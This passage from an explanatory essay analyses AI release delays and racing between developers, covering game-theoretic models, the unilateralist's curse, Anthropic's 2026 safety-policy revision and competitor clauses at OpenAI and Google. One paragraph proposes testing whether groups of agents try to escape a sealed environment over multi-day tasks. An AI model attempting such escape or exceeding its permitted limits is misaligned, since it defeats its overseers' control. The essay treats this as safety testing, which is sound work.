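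### What a delay should specify

In the worked example, suppose the developer spends its three months on general safety work instead of the test. If this work removes 8.3% of the remaining risk each month, the risk falls from 2% to about 1.5%, and waiting is worth about 63 points. That is better than the 58 points from releasing now, but much worse than the 80 points from waiting for the test, because the developer still would not know which systems to withhold. If the work is half as productive, waiting is worth about 58 points, no more than releasing now.

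Before a delay begins, the developer should decide what question it wants to answer, which test will answer it, when it will decide, and what result would make it wait longer. For a model that will do AI research, the developer might ask whether large groups of agents stay within their permitted limits during tasks that last several days. It could test this by running 300 such tasks in a sealed environment. If the agents never tried to get out, the highest plausible rate of attempts would be about 1% of tasks, by the rule of three. A single attempt would extend the delay until the developer had found the cause, fixed it and run the test again.

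A delay matters because a company in a hurry may cut its tests short. Under annawang's proposal, a company would have to file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using that version for anything except safety testing. The minimum might later rise to 90 days, since some faults appear only when many agents work together or a task runs for a long time. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if a company needed a corrected model to stop one that was already doing damage.

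A fixed minimum delay does not settle what the company should do if the results are bad or unclear when the time is up. Anthropic's promise to extend its six-week delay if necessary has a similar problem, because outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps it unless they know beforehand which results would be good enough to end the delay.

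## What rivals do while one developer waits

The worked example has so far included only one developer. Another company may release a similar system during the three months of testing, and the first developer's delay may then prevent no harm. Companies often give this as their reason for not slowing down alone.

### A rival in the worked example

Suppose both companies build their systems the same way, so either both are dangerous or neither is. With probability *r*, the rival releases its system while the developer is still testing. The developer's test prevents a disaster only when the system is dangerous and the test catches it, which has a 1.6% chance. If the rival releases in that case, the world loses the 2,000 points anyway. Waiting is therefore worth about

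80 − 0.016 × 2,000 × *r* = 80 − 32*r*

Releasing now is worth 58 points, so waiting is better if *r*, the chance that the rival releases during the wait, is below about 70%. Even if the rival were certain to release, waiting would be worth only 10 points less. A developer whose nearest rival is six months behind can test for three months with little risk that the rival will release first.

The formula depends on several assumptions, which bias the result in different directions.

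| Assumption | Bias | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both systems have the same danger | Against waiting | If the dangers are unrelated and the rival releases regardless, waiting keeps its whole 22-point advantage |
| The rival's system brings no benefits | Against waiting | If it could replace a safe system that the test wrongly flags, waiting is better up to an *r* of about 82% |
| The rival learns nothing from the test | Against waiting | If the developer shares a bad result and the rival acts on it, *r* falls |
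| The rival's system is no more dangerous | For waiting | If it is dangerous in a further 1% of cases, and an early release would have kept it off the market, waiting is better only up to an *r* of a little over 40% |
| Falling behind does no lasting damage | For waiting | The developer may lose customers, research funds and influence over regulation |

A developer that considers its rivals careless will worry most about the last two assumptions. But its rivals may consider it careless too, and then each company has a reason to hurry that the others would dispute.

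### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The rival's choice also depends on what it expects the developer to do. Suppose each company values both the good of the world and its own position. If both wait for the test, the world gets 80 points. If either releases now, the world gets 58, because one early release exposes everyone to the danger. A company that releases alone also gains a private advantage at the other's expense.

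If that advantage is 30 points, the payoffs are as follows, with the developer's first and the rival's second:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 80, 80 | 28, 88 |
| **Developer releases** | 88, 28 | 58, 58 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each company does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release and get 58 instead of the 80 they would get if both waited.

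If the advantage is only 10 points, the incentives change:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 80, 80 | 48, 68 |
| **Developer releases** | 68, 48 | 58, 58 |

This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each company wants to wait if the other waits and to release if the other releases. The developer should wait if it thinks there is more than about a 45% chance that the rival will wait.

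The world gains 22 points when both companies wait. A company that can gain more than that by releasing alone is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that would gain less is in a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma is more likely when customers switch easily and less likely when the law makes companies pay for the harm they cause. In a stag hunt, a company will wait if it has reliable evidence that its rival is waiting, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody also has to change the payoffs. A 10-point fine for early release would turn the prisoner's dilemma in the first table into a stag hunt.

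In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then dispute it. They argue that racing makes a country or company sacrifice safety, that people overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, racing is against a developer's own interest.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, also denies that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but he draws a less hopeful conclusion. He thinks some companies close to the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the worked example, a rival certain its system was safe would value immediate release at 100 points and waiting for the test at about 90. It would prefer that both companies release, so no promise from the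 developer could persuade it to wait, but evidence that the danger was real might.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

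The teams may also dislike losing to each other. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and another team's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If the teams know one another's skill, the leader's level of safety is

lead over the second team / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

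The average risk depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the model when skill is spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| Teams and enmity | They know nobody's skill | Each knows its own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them increase the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about rivals' progress. A team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress gains little by cutting safety slightly, because the cut probably won't decide who wins. If two teams know they are almost level, a slight cut can decide the race, so each has a reason to cut further than the other.

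Public scores that show which company is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous. But the model covers only information about skill. In a stag hunt, companies need to know how cautious the others are, and knowing this can make them safer. The model also gives each team a single choice, so teams cannot respond to one another over time.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a later experiment in which players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The players' attitudes to risk alone could not explain their choices. A laboratory game is weak evidence about how executives behave, but this one suggests that a company's caution depends partly on its position in the race, and that rivals' reactions to each other can spread that caution or undo it.

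### The unilateralist's curse

Careful developers can release a dangerous system even if they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and anyone can take a certain action alone. If each member relies on their own judgment, someone will act more often than is best for the group.

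Suppose five developers can each release the same dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

With 20 developers it would be 88%. The decision effectively belongs to the most optimistic developer, who is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI development may follow this pattern. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could build a leading model, so far fewer developers matter. The chance is also lower if developers tend to make the same mistakes, and would be only 10% if all five always agreed.

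A developer can partly protect itself by asking why nobody else has released the system. Suppose each of the five also wrongly judges one safe system in ten to be dangerous. If one developer judges the system safe and the other four judge it dangerous, the chance of danger rises from 2% to about 94% by Bayes' rule. The developer that judged it safe should therefore trust the others, if they judged independently and withheld the system because they thought it was dangerous, not because it wasn't ready.

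The group could also agree to follow the majority, which is one form of the conformity that Bostrom and his colleagues recommend. It would then release the dangerous system only if at least three of the five developers made the same mistake, which lowers the chance of release to 0.9%. Giving every developer a veto would be safer still but would wrongly block 41% of safe systems.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020) objects that people who acted without society's consent have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to require everyone's permission for ordinary inventions, but a weaker one for irreversible releases.

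### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause alone

In its first safety policy (2023), Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety procedures. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this wording in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* to show how firm the promise seemed.

The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund note that the exception at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the American government to act.

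In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise and made three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
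- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if other developers did not follow. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other developers strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

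In a close race with one careless competitor, neither of the first two commitments applies. Both require strong or clear evidence about other companies, so Anthropic has no duty to wait if it cannot tell what those companies are doing. Under a rule-out standard, by contrast, doubt about a model is a reason to hold it back. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and by July it had added that it would "strongly consider" doing so in cases the commitments do not cover.

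Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) adds three more reasons:

- **Unclear evidence.** Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
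- **Politics.** The American government had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and had not responded to growing capabilities with safety rules.
- **Impossible requirements.** The old policy implied that Anthropic would one day have to protect its weights from the most capable governments, which RAND considered impossible at present without help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky thought meeting the last requirement might mean pausing for years. He feared that a company pausing on unclear evidence would seem to be crying wolf, though he could imagine circumstances in which pausing to raise the alarm was the best option. He also predicted that such a policy would not make any leading company slow down significantly on its own. The delays later in 2026 lasted days or weeks, so they are evidence that a company will accept a short delay on its own, but not that it would accept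 a long one.

Critics argue that a promise sets no threshold if the company drops it under pressure. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of Anthropic, recalls its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, one critic argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that a pause really depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea. Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change was better than breaking the promise silently, but expects companies to excuse anything by pointing to worse rivals. Chris Painter of METR worries that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm.

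Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy, replies that it did make clear where the lines were. He says its purpose was always to lead to regulation, which he now considers very unlikely. Karnofsky adds that the policy pushed Anthropic to build stronger defenses against people trying to trick its models into giving dangerous help.

The critics are right that the promise fails as a limit on risk, because if a company will move a threshold when it becomes hard to keep, the threshold gives no protection at that point. But the promise did lead to better safeguards before then. The new commitments have the same weakness, because Anthropic can revise them too.

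### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

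The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser clause. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry because they protect society only if every relevant company adopts them, and it says Google's own adoption "may depend on" whether others do the same. It lists no tests that must be met before Google can use weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival has already done, which outsiders can check more easily than a forecast. The clause also requires OpenAI to remain more careful than the careless rival, which keeps it from becoming the least careful developer. But it allows OpenAI to lower its standards almost to that rival's level, and if every company had the same clause, one careless developer could lower the standards of all of them.

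### When marginal risk is a sound argument

These clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond what other systems already pose. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, withholding a new one may protect nobody.

The argument that a new system adds little danger because a similar one is available is sound if the other system already exists, nobody can withdraw it, and the people who might do harm can use it as easily as the new one. But the argument also limits what the developer can claim in favor of release, because the new system will usually add little benefit for the same reason.

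Companies that follow this argument can bring about a worse outcome when they rely on forecasts of each other's behavior. Suppose the two companies in the worked example are each certain that the other will release. Each calculates that waiting is worth 48 points and releasing is worth 58, so both release. Each forecast comes true because the other company made the same one, and the world gets 58 points instead of the 80 it would get if both waited.

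Judging a new model's risk against that of models already available can also let the acceptable risk rise without limit. If each company may release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, the acceptable risk will be almost 11 times higher after 25 releases, although no single increase looks large. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, prevents this.

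If Anthropic judges that the whole industry poses a high risk and uses marginal risk to help justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. These requirements make the argument harder to use casually, but two companies could still each cite the other to justify going ahead.

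### Who a restriction delays

How much danger a model adds depends on who has it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, July 2026) models this for a developer deciding whether to publish its weights. Skilled attackers, such as governments and organized criminals, may be able to steal the model or find a substitute, but many defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, cannot. Restricting the model may then delay the defenders more than the attackers.

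In Commey's main illustration, skilled attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders need about 1.43. After one year, the chance that a group still has no substitute is

e^(−λ*t*)

where λ is its yearly rate of finding one and *t* is the time in years. This gives 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders, so publication gives more new access to the defenders. But casual attackers, who have almost no substitutes, gain most of all. Commey therefore finds that faster substitution by skilled attackers strengthens the case for publication but does not settle it.

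He compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, such as how much misuse casual attackers would cause and how much defenders would gain:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model under the developer's control | 18.3% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

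These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not probabilities that each policy is right. Keeping control is best in 7.7% to 32.3% of cases, depending on how wide a range Commey uses. He also takes the expected irreversible loss as an input. In the main illustration, that loss is about two-fifths of the benefits of publishing with safeguards, about the same as in the worked example. A far larger loss could make keeping control the best policy much more often.

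Commey's results are more useful for designing a delay. Early access protects people only if the chosen defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes the weights. In the main illustration, the best head start is 1.72 years and succeeds about 72% of the time. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. If defenders need an average of two years to finish repairs and attackers need an average of three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. A developer that restricts a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, should therefore measure how quickly defenders are fixing flaws instead of assuming that a head start is enough by itself.

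### Conditional commitments and shared triggers

A developer that fears falling behind can promise to wait if its rivals wait. In a stag hunt, this *conditional commitment* can be enough if each company can check what the others are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company still gains by breaking the agreement, so the agreement also needs a penalty for doing so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies a different remedy, in which companies promise in advance to donate much of any enormous profit. It extends the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues and finds that companies would often benefit from joining. Sharing the profit reduces the gap between winning and losing, so companies have less incentive to cut back on safety.

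Conditional promises can fail if everyone waits for someone else to act first. If every company adopted Anthropic's second commitment and none had strong evidence about the others, they could all keep their word without delaying. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect once a stated number of countries have ratified them. AI companies could similarly agree to a pause that begins when, for example, the four leading developers have signed and admitted inspectors.

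A *shared trigger* goes further, because one company's discovery can make all of them stop. Suppose five developers have systems with the same possible danger, and each runs its own version of the test in the worked example, with independent errors. If any two flags stop everyone, the group catches about 99% of dangerous systems and wrongly stops 2.3% of safe ones, compared with 80% and 5% for one developer alone. If a single flag were enough, the group would wrongly stop 23% of safe systems. The advantage shrinks if the tests share weaknesses. The arrangement also depends on companies honestly reporting bad results that would halt their own work.

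Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that by early 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei proposed compulsory waits between models, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules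 to suit themselves.

If these leaders mean what they say, the leading American companies may be in a situation closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down, so public support for a pause is consistent with either game. Their willingness to accept inspections and penalties themselves would be better evidence. They would also need government help, because competitors that privately agree to delay their products may break competition law, and a private agreement cannot bind a company that refuses to join.
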